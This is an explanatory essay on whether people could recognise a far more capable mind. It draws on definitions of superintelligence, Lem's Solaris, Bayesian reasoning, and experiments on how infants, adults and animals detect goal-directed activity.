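# Recognising an intelligence far more capable than our own

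## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence, but the definition applies equally to an extraterrestrial mind or a collective mind made up of many smaller ones. Whether people would recognise such a mind if they met one is a separate question from whether any exists, and it has two parts. The first is whether an observer could tell that a mind far more capable than any human was at work. The second is whether the observer would notice that it was pursuing goals at all.

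The best-known fictional treatment of the problem is *Solaris* (1961), a novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. An ocean of dark, jelly-like matter covers almost all of a distant planet and controls its orbit. It throws up enormous structures, some of them crystalline and as large as continents, which dissolve about as quickly as they form. Scientists have studied the ocean for generations. Their discipline, solaristics, has elaborate names for everything the ocean does, but no accepted account of what any of it is for. Some reason that a thinking ocean would want to talk to them, and conclude from its failure to answer that it is mindless or dying. When the crew of a research station bombards the ocean with X-rays, living copies of people from the crew's memories appear on board, and nobody can work out whether these are a torment, a gift or an accident. Brians notes in his *Study Materials*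 on the novel that the rival theories "succeed only in revealing the minds of the interpreters".

The story is useful because the scientists fail in a specific way. They have seen the ocean's activity, measured it and named its parts, but they still don't understand it. The story is not evidence about real minds, since a novelist can make an ocean as hard to understand as he likes.

### What counts as a superintelligence

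In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

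The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and his 2014 book established the modern use of the term. The book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" leaves room for a few things that people would still do better.

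*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. Christof Koch, reviewing the book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, gives the example of a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about spacetime, where Einstein needed a decade. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that splits into parallel parts. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, require that its overall performance vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system, which rules out every existing company and government. A quality superintelligence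 can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do things that no other animal can. Bostrom holds that all three forms could accomplish the same things in the long run, because each could eventually build the others.

An observer would presumably find some kinds of superintelligence easier to spot than others. A speed superintelligence might produce work that looks human but is finished far faster than humans could manage, which the observer could notice by timing it. A quality superintelligence might produce things the observer has no way to identify.

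### Intelligence as achieving goals

Good and Bostrom both rely on words such as "intellectual" and "cognitive", which are hard to apply to an ocean. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a definition that would cover any system. They found that ten definitions of human intelligence proposed by psychologists had much in common. An intelligent individual interacts with something outside itself. It can succeed or fail, which implies a goal. It also copes with circumstances it could not fully foresee, which implies learning. Their summary reads: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

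Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into mathematics. The agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a reward, a number that measures how good its situation is. The environment can be anything that a computer program could describe, from a coin-guessing game to chess. The agent's score is the sum of the total rewards it can expect in every environment, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. Every extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation, because the crude learner gets some reward in almost every environment and Deep Blue only plays chess. No one can compute the score exactly, since no general procedure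 finds the shortest program. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition and leave practical tests for later.

The definition places no limits on the agent's inner workings, so it can apply to neurons, silicon or a planetary ocean. It also ties intelligence to the agent's effects on the world. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with no goal, or no wish to act on the world, might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be "unobservable".

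In Legg and Hutter's framework, the tester decides what earns a reward and therefore knows the goal, but someone trying to recognise an unknown mind may not. The scientists on Solaris have only a record of what the ocean does, and from it they must work out both what the ocean is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. Psychologists who test animals have a milder version of this problem. They cannot explain a task to a rat and can only reward it for the right behaviour, so a poor result may mean that the rat could not do the task or that it never found out what the task was. Rats also learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, which a test designed around human eyesight would miss.

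### If intelligence is not one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence cannot be reduced to a single quantity, though "far more capable than our own" makes it sound like one. They accept that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But to measure that capacity with one number, somebody would have to sort all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, score the system on every type and combine the scores. None of these choices has a uniquely right answer. A system might score 3.56 on one model and get a very different result on another that is about equally plausible. Human beings are also a poor yardstick. They achieve their goals only in a narrow range of possible environments, which excludes the deep sea and interstellar space, and they cannot detect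 electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it does not. They expect artificial intelligence to be strange. They think it will be better than us at some things and worse at others, and that even within one field it may combine real insight with mistakes that hardly any human would make. Their main example is image-recognition programs, which can label a huge range of pictures correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. This error would place a program far below us on a single scale of intelligence, but they cite later experiments which found that these programs respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody treats those as proof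 that humans lack general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's score seems to answer the objection to a single, non-arbitrary number only in part. It weights environments by simplicity rather than human taste, but it measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a constant of ten bits could change that weight a thousandfold.

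We can still compare some minds without agreeing on how much weight each environment deserves. If one mind does at least as well as another in every environment and much better in most, every possible weighting puts it ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for broad comparisons when they grant that chess programs are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric". So a mind far more capable than ours can still mean one that could reach nearly all the goals people can reach, in nearly all the circumstances in which people can reach them, and a great many others. It could fail at a few tasks people can do and still qualify, unless those tasks were given nearly all the weight.

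Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that artificial intelligence will ever be superior to people at everything. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. If they are right, a mind could still be far more capable than ours in a weaker sense, at a stated set of things. Bostrom, writing for Edge, listed planning, strategy, persuasion and manipulation among the strengths of a superintelligence. A mind with those strengths could presumably get its way in most matters, even if people were still better at some other things.

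The strangeness matters more for recognition than the lack of a single scale does. A single absurd mistake or brilliant performance is poor evidence of how intelligent a system is in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also suggest that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to understand what it is doing. They find the goals of an octopus hard enough to understand, even though an octopus, like us, has to find food and a mate.

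### Whether the mind feels anything

Lem's scientists suppose that the ocean is sentient, or capable of feeling. One could settle everything discussed so far without knowing whether they are right. Some older definitions of intelligence do include awareness. James Drever's 1952 definition, which Legg and Hutter reproduce, requires the individual to be aware, however dimly, that its behaviour is relevant to an objective. Legg and Hutter keep the objective but drop the awareness, because they argue that defining intelligence through something like consciousness only shifts the problem to defining consciousness.

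Goal-directed behaviour does not require feeling either. Behaviour is goal-directed if it is organised around producing some outcome and changes when circumstances would otherwise prevent that outcome. An autopilot that changes heading when the wind shifts fits this definition, and few people think it feels anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. We can take this stance without assuming that the system feels anything.

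Koch asks in Scientific American whether feeling something would change how an artificial mind acts, and he leaves the question unanswered. The answer hardly matters for recognition, because any effect of feeling on what a mind does would show in its behaviour, and without such an effect an observer of behaviour would have nothing to find. Whether the mind feels anything could still matter enormously morally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a strange intelligence might lack the usual connection between being clever and being able to feel, so finding one would not establish the other.

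### The steps of recognition

Recognising such a mind takes several steps, and each can fail in its own way. First, the mind's activity must have a physical effect that reaches the observer. That effect may be too faint or too distant to detect, or too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Legg and Hutter's agent that never acts on the world also fails at this step, because even a clever observer cannot recognise a mind that has no detectable effect.

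Next, the observer has to pick the trace out from everything else. The observer may already have the data but see no pattern in them. Legg and Hutter's remark about randomness explains why this failure is hard to rule out. A sequence is random if it has no regularity, but nobody can check for every possible regularity. A sequence that passes every available test for randomness may still have a deeper structure that the tests miss. Someone who knows the tests can even construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them.

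The observer must then judge whether the pattern is goal-directed, and could be wrong either way. People may see purpose in a storm, or mistake a purposeful process for a geological one. Control of the orbit is the best clue the ocean of Solaris provides, since holding a planet on course looks like maintaining an outcome despite disturbances. Yet Brians compares it with the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the Earth maintains conditions favourable to life, and one can describe such regulation without supposing that anybody is behind it.

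An observer who is sure that the activity has a goal may still be wrong about which one. Lem's crew look for motives they know, such as cruelty and kindness, and would entirely miss a goal that depends on concepts humans lack.

Success can also mislead an observer about the level of ability, because a less intelligent agent sometimes does better than a more intelligent one. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for each "yes". By the thirteenth round any sensible player says "yes" each time, and on the thirteenth "yes" the man pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A dull player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Some environments also give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent looks highly intelligent. To judge ability from results, an observer therefore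 needs some idea of what the agent knew and how hard its problem was. The observer also needs to be right about the goal, because a player who is trying to lose looks very bad to anyone who assumes he wants to win.

### Weighing the evidence

At every step the observer holds a belief with some degree of confidence and then learns something new. Bayes' rule states how far the new evidence should move the belief. In its simplest form it uses odds:

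odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose that one unexplained pattern in a thousand comes from a mind, and that a certain regularity appears in 80 percent of the patterns that minds produce but in only 2 percent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 2, or 40. Out of 100,000 unexplained patterns, 100 come from minds, and 80 of those show the regularity. Of the other 99,900, about 1,998 also show it. A pattern with the regularity therefore has an 80 in 2,078 chance of coming from a mind, a little under 4 percent. The chance is low despite the strong evidence because so few of the patterns come from minds. A second piece of evidence of the same strength, independent of the first, would raise it to about 62 percent.

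Good was a Bayesian. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence, not even God's appearance, could have changed a disbelief of exactly 100 percent. Likewise, no evidence can persuade someone who starts with odds of zero for a superintelligence, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. The solarists who took the ocean's silence for mindlessness were wrong, or at least too quick. Silence is evidence against a thinking ocean only to the extent that a thinking ocean would have been more likely to answer than a mindless one. The solarists could estimate reasonably well how often mindless oceans stay silent, but they had no sample of thinking oceans and could rely only on their experience of people.

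## How humans and other animals notice goal-directed activity

The scientists in Lem's novel judge the ocean by long, explicit argument, but people usually decide much faster whether something has a goal, by watching how it moves. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied which movements lead people to see a goal. Their findings apply once an observer has picked out some activity and must judge whether it is goal-directed. If a superintelligence's activity lacked the usual cues, people could watch it and still not recognise an agent, meaning something that acts on its own account.

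### Moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The film-makers used cardboard shapes and moved them slightly between frames. Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she was calling the large triangle "He" by the end of her report. The other 33 saw living things, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man arrives to meet a girl, finds that she has brought another man, fights him and then chases the girl round a room.

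A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, so it proves little that they did. More interestingly, they mostly agreed about the shapes' character and motives. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. Heider and Simmel tentatively traced these judgements to timing and contact. For instance, the large triangle hits more often than it is hit, and the disc withdraws while the triangles are fighting.

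A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, although the questions encouraged this by asking what kind of person each shape was. This time the stories varied far more. One student saw a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another saw parents quarrelling over a child. It seems people can agree that they are watching agents but disagree about what the agents want. They can also attribute goals to the wrong thing, as they did here, where the only goals belonged to the people who moved the cardboard shapes.

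### Efficient routes round obstacles

One obvious cue to agency is that a thing starts moving without anything pushing it. The psychologist David Premack proposed in 1990 that infants treat whatever seems to propel itself as acting intentionally. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews experiments pointing to another cue, whether a movement is an efficient way of getting somewhere.

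The series began in 1995 with *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues. The researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant gets bored and looks at it less, then change something and time how long the infant looks. A longer look suggests that the infant did not expect what happened. The infants in this study watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed two endings, one in which the ball made the same jump with nothing in its way and one in which it went straight to the other ball.

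Infants watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The obstacle was then removed, and the ball either went straight to the other ball or jumped as before. Infants who had only memorised the movement should be surprised by the straight path, because it was new, while those who saw the jump as a means of reaching the other ball should be surprised by the jump, because it was no longer needed. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the needless jump. A control group had first seen the ball make the same jump with the obstacle behind it, where it blocked nothing. Their looking times for the same two endings gave no sign that they had seen a goal in the jump.

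Self-started motion helps infants see goals but isn't necessary. Csibra reports that twelve-month-olds were more likely to see a goal in a ball that moved by itself than in one that another object had launched, but they still tended to see a goal in the launched ball if its path was efficient. In the experiments in *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), infants attributed goals even without any sign of life or self-propulsion.

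Csibra explains this by saying that infants take a "teleological stance", which resembles Dennett's intentional stance but leaves out beliefs and desires. The infant considers the behaviour, the surroundings and the end state together, and counts the behaviour as goal-directed if it is an efficient way to reach that state in those surroundings. Someone who knows two of the three can work out the third. In one animation, a large ball follows a small one, goes round a narrow gap that the small ball has passed through, and leaves the screen without catching it. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the researchers widened the gap and the large ball still took the detour. They also looked longer when the small ball stopped and the large one travelled straight past it. They had apparently inferred a goal they never saw the ball achieve. In another animation, a screen hid whatever the ball was jumping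 over, and infants of the same age looked longer if the screen was then removed and there was nothing behind it.

Looking times are an indirect measure, and psychologists have long worried that infants just look at whatever is visually new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) pooled 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and people, covering 1,899 infants, and found that visual novelty and violated expectations each affect looking time independently. In the jumping-ball experiment, novelty would in any case have made the infants look longer at the straight path.

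It is less clear whether infants can use a goal to predict an action. An earlier study had suggested that eleven-month-olds expect a hand to keep reaching for the same object after it has swapped places with another. When several laboratories repeated the test for *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), the infants looked ahead to the hand's old path rather than to the old object. Slightly older infants do better on a different task. Schingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal*, offered an agent two identical outcomes that took different amounts of effort to reach, and infants of 14 to 16 months looked more towards the one that took less. Perhaps the ability to recognise an efficient action after seeing it develops some time before the ability to predict one.

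Whether a path is efficient depends on the obstacles in the way, and someone observing an unfamiliar mind may not know what those are. Infants in the control group saw a jump with no reason for it and did not see a goal. A person watching a superintelligence steer round a hazard that no human instrument can detect would be in much the same position. The infants who saw the screen did better because they supposed that something must be behind it, and adults can reason in the same way about unseen constraints. But an observer who can imagine any obstacle can make any path look efficient, including that of a falling leaf. The observer therefore needs to check whether the supposed goal predicts anything, and a later section describes formal tests for this.

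### Pursuit that people fail to notice

Chasing is one of the most vivid forms of apparent agency, and experimenters can easily vary it by degrees. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) showed people identical moving discs, one of which (the "wolf") might be following another (the "sheep"), so people could identify the wolf only by its motion. The researchers controlled how far the wolf's heading could stray from a direct line to the sheep, which they called chasing subtlety. At 0 degrees the wolf always heads straight for the sheep, and at 30 degrees it can head anywhere within 30 degrees on either side of that line. People detected the chase well up to about 30 degrees, but did much worse at 60 degrees.

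Some geometry shows how little the wolf gives up by being so hard to detect. While the sheep is still some way off, a wolf whose heading is off by an angle *a* approaches it at cos *a* times its full speed. If every heading up to a limit of θ on either side is equally likely, the average is

average approach speed ÷ full speed = sin θ ÷ θ

with θ in radians. At a limit of 30 degrees the wolf keeps about 95 percent of its direct approach speed, and at 60 degrees it keeps about 83 percent. It therefore loses only a sixth of its speed towards the sheep while becoming much harder to recognise as a pursuer. In another version of the task, people steered the sheep themselves and tried not to get caught. They did worst against wolves with intermediate limits, since the most direct wolves were easy to spot and the most erratic ones hardly pursued anything.

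A pursuer can also hide a chase by interrupting it. *Chasing vs. Stalking* describes a similar game in which the wolf repeatedly stopped chasing to stand still, jiggle on the spot or move at random, while the other shapes did the same. Standing still and jiggling did not help the wolf much. Random movement did, but only in long stretches, not scattered moments. People could apparently connect bits of pursuit more easily when the wolf stayed in place between them than when it moved at random.

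An observer also has to be looking at the right pair of objects. In the experiments in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, people had to search a crowded display to find a chase, whereas a single red dot among green ones would stand out at once. Each extra object on the screen added twice as much to their search time as it did when they were looking for objects of the same colour.

All of this suggests that a mind's pursuit of a goal can go unnoticed even if the mind isn't trying to hide it. The best route to a distant goal often involves moving away from it for a while, as when a chess player gives up a piece or a company sells at a loss to win customers. A more capable mind can presumably plan over more steps and find more such routes. If its steps towards the goal were also spread among long stretches of other activity, an observer relying on how its behaviour looks would have little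 chance of noticing that it was pursuing one.

The experiments show people shapes on a screen for a matter of seconds, so they don't measure how well people detect a plan that runs for years. They do show that the visual impression of pursuit can disappear while plenty of evidence of pursuit remains. Someone who ignored the wolf's heading and recorded only its distance from the sheep every second would see that distance keep shrinking, unless the sheep was outrunning the wolf. But that person would first have to suspect that this distance, out of all those on the screen, was worth recording.

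### Activity at the wrong speed

The shapes in these films move at roughly the pace of people, which matters for how much of a mind people see in them. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, asked 240 people to rate some of a set of 22 things, from sloths and hummingbirds to a rock, on how fast they move and how much they appear to have a mind. The more a thing's speed differed from human speed, whether faster or slower, the less mind people attributed to it. The average correlation was between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups. The weight of an animal's brain did not predict its mind rating.

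People bring many beliefs about sloths to such a survey, so the researchers also varied speed directly. They showed 63 students films of robots, animated shapes and toy figures moving at a natural human speed, at 7 to 45 percent of that speed, and at 2.5 to 8 times that speed. The students attributed the most mind to figures moving at human speed. Another 49 students rated pedestrians walking at an ordinary pace as more intelligent and competent than slow or fast walkers.

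The last experiment involved a purple blob that oozes down a street eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, and only the speed of the people in the background changed. The 94 students who took part attributed the most mind to the blob when its pace matched that of the people around it. Speed relative to humans therefore seems to affect how much mind people attribute to something, though the effect was small, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings.

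There is some doubt about what these ratings measure. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) had people watch slow, average and fast walkers, and found that the average walkers got more positive ratings and fewer negative ones in general. They suggest that the original result may reflect goodwill towards people who move normally rather than a perception that they have more mind. Preston, who worked on both papers, is partly revising her own finding. The new explanation fits the pedestrians well, but it is harder to say whether it also fits robots and a car-eating blob, because the later studies only used people walking.

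Even on the original reading, the bias only makes something seem less mindful, and people can still see it. Morewedge and colleagues made sure that viewers could recognise every action in the robot films at every speed. They also suggest that the fastest robots may have seemed automated. A speed superintelligence might therefore not give itself away by finishing its work too quickly, because people might notice the speed but take it as a sign of machinery that nobody is directing.

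At more extreme speeds, people may not see any activity to judge. Scharf (2018), in *Maximum Alienness*, argues that we are sensitive to only a narrow range of timescales and could miss life outside that range. He gives the example of plants, which seem to do almost nothing until a time-lapse film shows them reaching and exploring. He wonders whether the tarry mess of chemicals in fossil fuels could be a brief view of a living system that works over hundreds of millions of years, or whether a rock under cosmic rays might be alive in some very slow way. He offers no evidence for either idea, and he is writing about life, which need not have complex goals.

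Still, the point about time applies to minds as well. Instruments have largely solved the problem for fast processes, since physicists can study events lasting a millionth of a billionth of a second. For slow processes, it is harder to make up for a short human life. Time-lapse photography works on plants because someone can leave a camera running for a month. If a process takes a million years, the five thousand years of written history cover only half of one percent of it, and nearly all other evidence has to come from whatever traces it left.

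### Seeing too many agents and too few

Many researchers who study agency detection have worried about the opposite mistake, which is seeing agency where there is none. People see faces in clouds and curse their computers. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) notes that adults distracted by another task are more likely to explain natural events by purpose, saying for example that the sun shines in order to nurture life. It also notes that a car seems mindless while it responds predictably but seems to have a mind of its own once it starts to lurch and stall.

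The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that people evolved to see agents too readily because a false alarm usually does less harm than missing a real agent. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses a little time, but failing to notice a real bear could kill him. The psychologist Justin Barrett developed this into the theory that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that is triggered by slight evidence of an agent, and he used it to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

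Let *p* be the chance that a rustle in the grass is a predator. Running away is worth it if *p* times the harm of being caught exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of running for nothing. If being caught is a hundred times worse, running is worth it whenever *p* is above 1 in 101. By this reasoning, an animal should run every time it hears a rustle that has a 2 percent chance of being a predator, even though it will be wrong 49 times out of 50.

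An animal, or a person, can run from a 2 percent chance of a predator while thinking that the noise is probably the wind. Direct tests have also given the theory little support. If the mechanism exists to protect people from danger, danger ought to make it more active. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The Boundary Conditions of the Hypersensitive Agency Detection Device*, put people in threatening situations and found little sign that they saw more agents. People also have to search a display laboriously to find a chase, which is some evidence against a detector that is triggered so easily, although that experiment measured how people find real chases and not how often they imagine them.

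Even if Guthrie and Barrett are right, their theory gives no reason to expect that people would notice a superintelligence. Evolution could make our ancestors over-sensitive only to agents they actually met, which were mostly animals and other people, with bodies of a familiar size moving at a familiar pace. People who readily see spirits in storms can therefore still miss a mind that has none of the cues they respond to.

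False alarms also matter because the more often people report purpose where there is none, the less a report of purpose should persuade others. Someone who correctly sensed a superintelligence by intuition would be hard to distinguish from someone who believed they had sensed a ghost.

### What animals grasp of us

Humans have never knowingly met a far more capable mind, but other animals meet us all the time and often notice us. For *Fear of the Human "Super Predator" Pervades the South African Savanna* (2023), Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues set up cameras and loudspeakers at waterholes in and around Kruger National Park. When an animal came to drink, the equipment played a recording of people talking calmly, lions growling, dogs barking, gunshots or birds. The animals were about twice as likely to run from the human voices as from the lions, and they abandoned the waterhole about 40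 percent faster.

The savanna animals had detected something dangerous, but they could run from a voice without any idea of what the speaker wanted. Chimpanzees can also respond to the apparent aim of an action, not only to its result. In *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) had an experimenter pass food to chimpanzees and sometimes fail to hand it over. In some of these trials he appeared unwilling, for example because he was teasing the animal, and in others he appeared to be trying and failing, for example because he was clumsy. The chimpanzees got no food either way, yet they made more fuss and left sooner when he seemed unwilling.

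It is less certain that chimpanzees understand what people believe. Csibra (2003) saw evidence that chimpanzees attribute goals and know what others can see, but none that they think of others as representing the world in their minds. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) reopened the question by finding that great apes look towards the place where a person with a false belief is about to search.

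None of these abilities amounts to understanding a long-term human purpose. The experimenter who would not hand over the grape was pretending to be mean to find out how chimpanzees understand intentions, so that he and his colleagues could publish the answer. The chimpanzee read the act about as well as anyone could from inside the enclosure, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it knew there was an experiment. Similarly, the impala at the waterhole runs from human voices in a park that humans maintain partly so that impala will survive. Its fear makes sense because people have hunted impala for so long, but it presumably knows nothing about conservation.

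By analogy, people might sense that something powerful was present, and even interpret some of its acts correctly, without any idea of the project those acts were part of. Interpreting one act correctly could mislead them, because they would feel that they understood more than they did.

The comparison applies only partly to humans. A person can suspect a purpose without knowing what it is and then test the suspicion, whereas a puzzled chimpanzee, as far as anyone knows, does not wonder whether it is in an experiment. People can also speed up a film of a plant, record the distance between two discs, and pass their measurements on to later generations. These abilities, all of which the solarists had, make up for much of what our intuitions miss, but they help most once somebody has thought of the right thing to measure.

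Impala have had a very long time to become afraid of human hunters, whereas we would have no such history with a far more capable intelligence. Animals without that history may not even recognise the danger. In his journal of the *Beagle* voyage, Charles Darwin describes Galápagos birds that had so little fear of people that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun.

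## Outward signs of pursuing, evaluating and creating goals

Besides watching how a thing moves, someone who suspects it has a goal can obstruct it, change what its actions lead to or spoil whatever it seems to be after, and see whether it behaves differently. The right test depends on which activity they are looking for. A system pursues a goal when it acts to bring about an outcome, evaluates when it weighs how much outcomes are worth, and creates a goal when it adopts an end it did not have before. A system can do one of these without the others. A guided missile, for example, pursues its target without weighing whether the target is worth hitting.

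### Pursuing

Something pursuing a goal can still reach it by a different route after a disturbance, whether accidental or deliberate. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses this idea to define an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, even when disturbed on the way. A team of builders and their materials form such a system. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess is another, since it arrives at the same answer even if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because shifting one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in its new orbit after being nudged.

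The definition applies to the builders and the house together, so an observer does not have to know which part is producing the result. This helps in recognising an unfamiliar mind, which might have no obvious boundary. Flint's example is a tree, which can grow a new trunk from its stump although no single part directs the growth.

A ball in a bowl or a valley also meets the definition, because it rolls back to the bottom wherever it is released. Flint accepts this as a weak case and compares it with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop an unaccompanied ball, but the robot can lift the ball over it. A system is more robust the more kinds of disturbance it can overcome and the larger those disturbances are. Flint sees no sharp line between the ball and the robot.

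Something can get around an obstacle without pursuing a goal. If someone dams a river, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point of the rim, and it may still reach the sea by another valley. The water is only moving downhill, although it looks as if it were finding a way round. One could show this by digging a channel that slopes down into a desert, because the river would take it and never reach the sea.

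A channel changes where a river's usual behaviour leads. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to define agency. An agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. Cheese lies on the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

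*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that *p* falls to 0.25. The mouse will usually land on the side it did not choose, and the two chances swap. A mouse that acts to get cheese should now set off to the left, away from where the cheese probably is. One that simply heads towards the smell would keep going right.

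A thermostat behaves like the second mouse. If a window is open, it runs the heater for longer, so its behaviour is goal-directed in the minimal sense that an autopilot's is. But if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. They make a similar point about a program that learns by trial and error and then stops learning. Training in a different world would have produced different behaviour, but the finished program generally won't adapt. An observer who finds something that pursues a goal may therefore have found the product of a mind that is elsewhere or no longer exists.

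The test can also miss an agent. It works only if the mouse knows that the ice has changed, either from many trials on the new ice or because someone has found a way to tell it. We can simply tell a person about a change, but nobody would know how to tell an unfamiliar mind. If its behaviour stayed the same, it might be indifferent to the change or unaware of it. The method of Kenton and colleagues also has trouble counting agents. When a person and a robot share a goal, it labels all their decisions as one agent's, so it would not reliably distinguish a single collective mind from many cooperating minds.

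Natural selection is harder than a thermostat to distinguish from the pursuit of a goal. When doctors start using a new antibiotic, a population of bacteria may change over many generations until most of them survive it. If the doctors switch drugs, the population may change again, reaching the same end by a new route because its old traits now have different effects. This requires no mind, since bacteria that happen to resist the drug leave more descendants. But the population changes only after the new drug has killed some of the bacteria. Similarly, a mouse that learns about ice by falling over changes its behaviour only after the fall. A system does something that selection and trial and error cannot do if it changes its behaviour before experiencing what the old behaviour now leads to.

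### Evaluating

A system that evaluates will give up some of one thing for more of another, but such trade-offs aren't enough to show that a system evaluates. If an animal crosses cold ground to reach better food, an experimenter can look for a trade-off by making the ground colder and seeing when the animal switches to the worse food nearby. But a weight hanging between two springs also comes to rest at a compromise between their pulls, and it shifts smoothly towards whichever spring someone stiffens. Checking that the trade-offs are consistent doesn't help much, because the springs behave with perfect consistency too.

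Gathering information before committing is harder to imitate. Suppose the mouse, on the original ice, could look for the cheese before choosing a side. It would then miss the cheese only by slipping, so its chance of getting it would be 0.75, compared with 0.70 if it simply went right. If the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, looking would raise the chance from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain five times as large. If the ice threw the mouse left or right at random, looking wouldn't help at all. An experimenter can vary where the cheese is likely to be and how slippery the ice is, and see whether the mouse takes more trouble to look when looking helps more. A radar dish also gathers information, but it turns at the same speed whether or not anyone can act on what it finds.

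A system that evaluates its goals should also abandon a goal that has lost its value. Psychologists have a standard test for this, which Adams and Dickinson used in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) to separate goal-directed action from habit. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and gave them another food whether they pressed or not. Next, with the lever removed, they put the rats off one of the two foods by letting them eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for the others it was the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had been put off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others did.

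All the rats had been ill, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. The lever produced nothing at the end, so the rats could not have learned from pressing it that they would now get food they disliked. Psychologists define a habit as a tendency to respond to a situation in a way that has been rewarded before, regardless of what the response now leads to. If the rats had only had a habit, both groups should have pressed equally, since pressing had been rewarded equally in both. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is no longer worth having. Natural selection cannot make that connection, because it would reduce lever-pressing only after the rats that pressed had fared worse than the rest.

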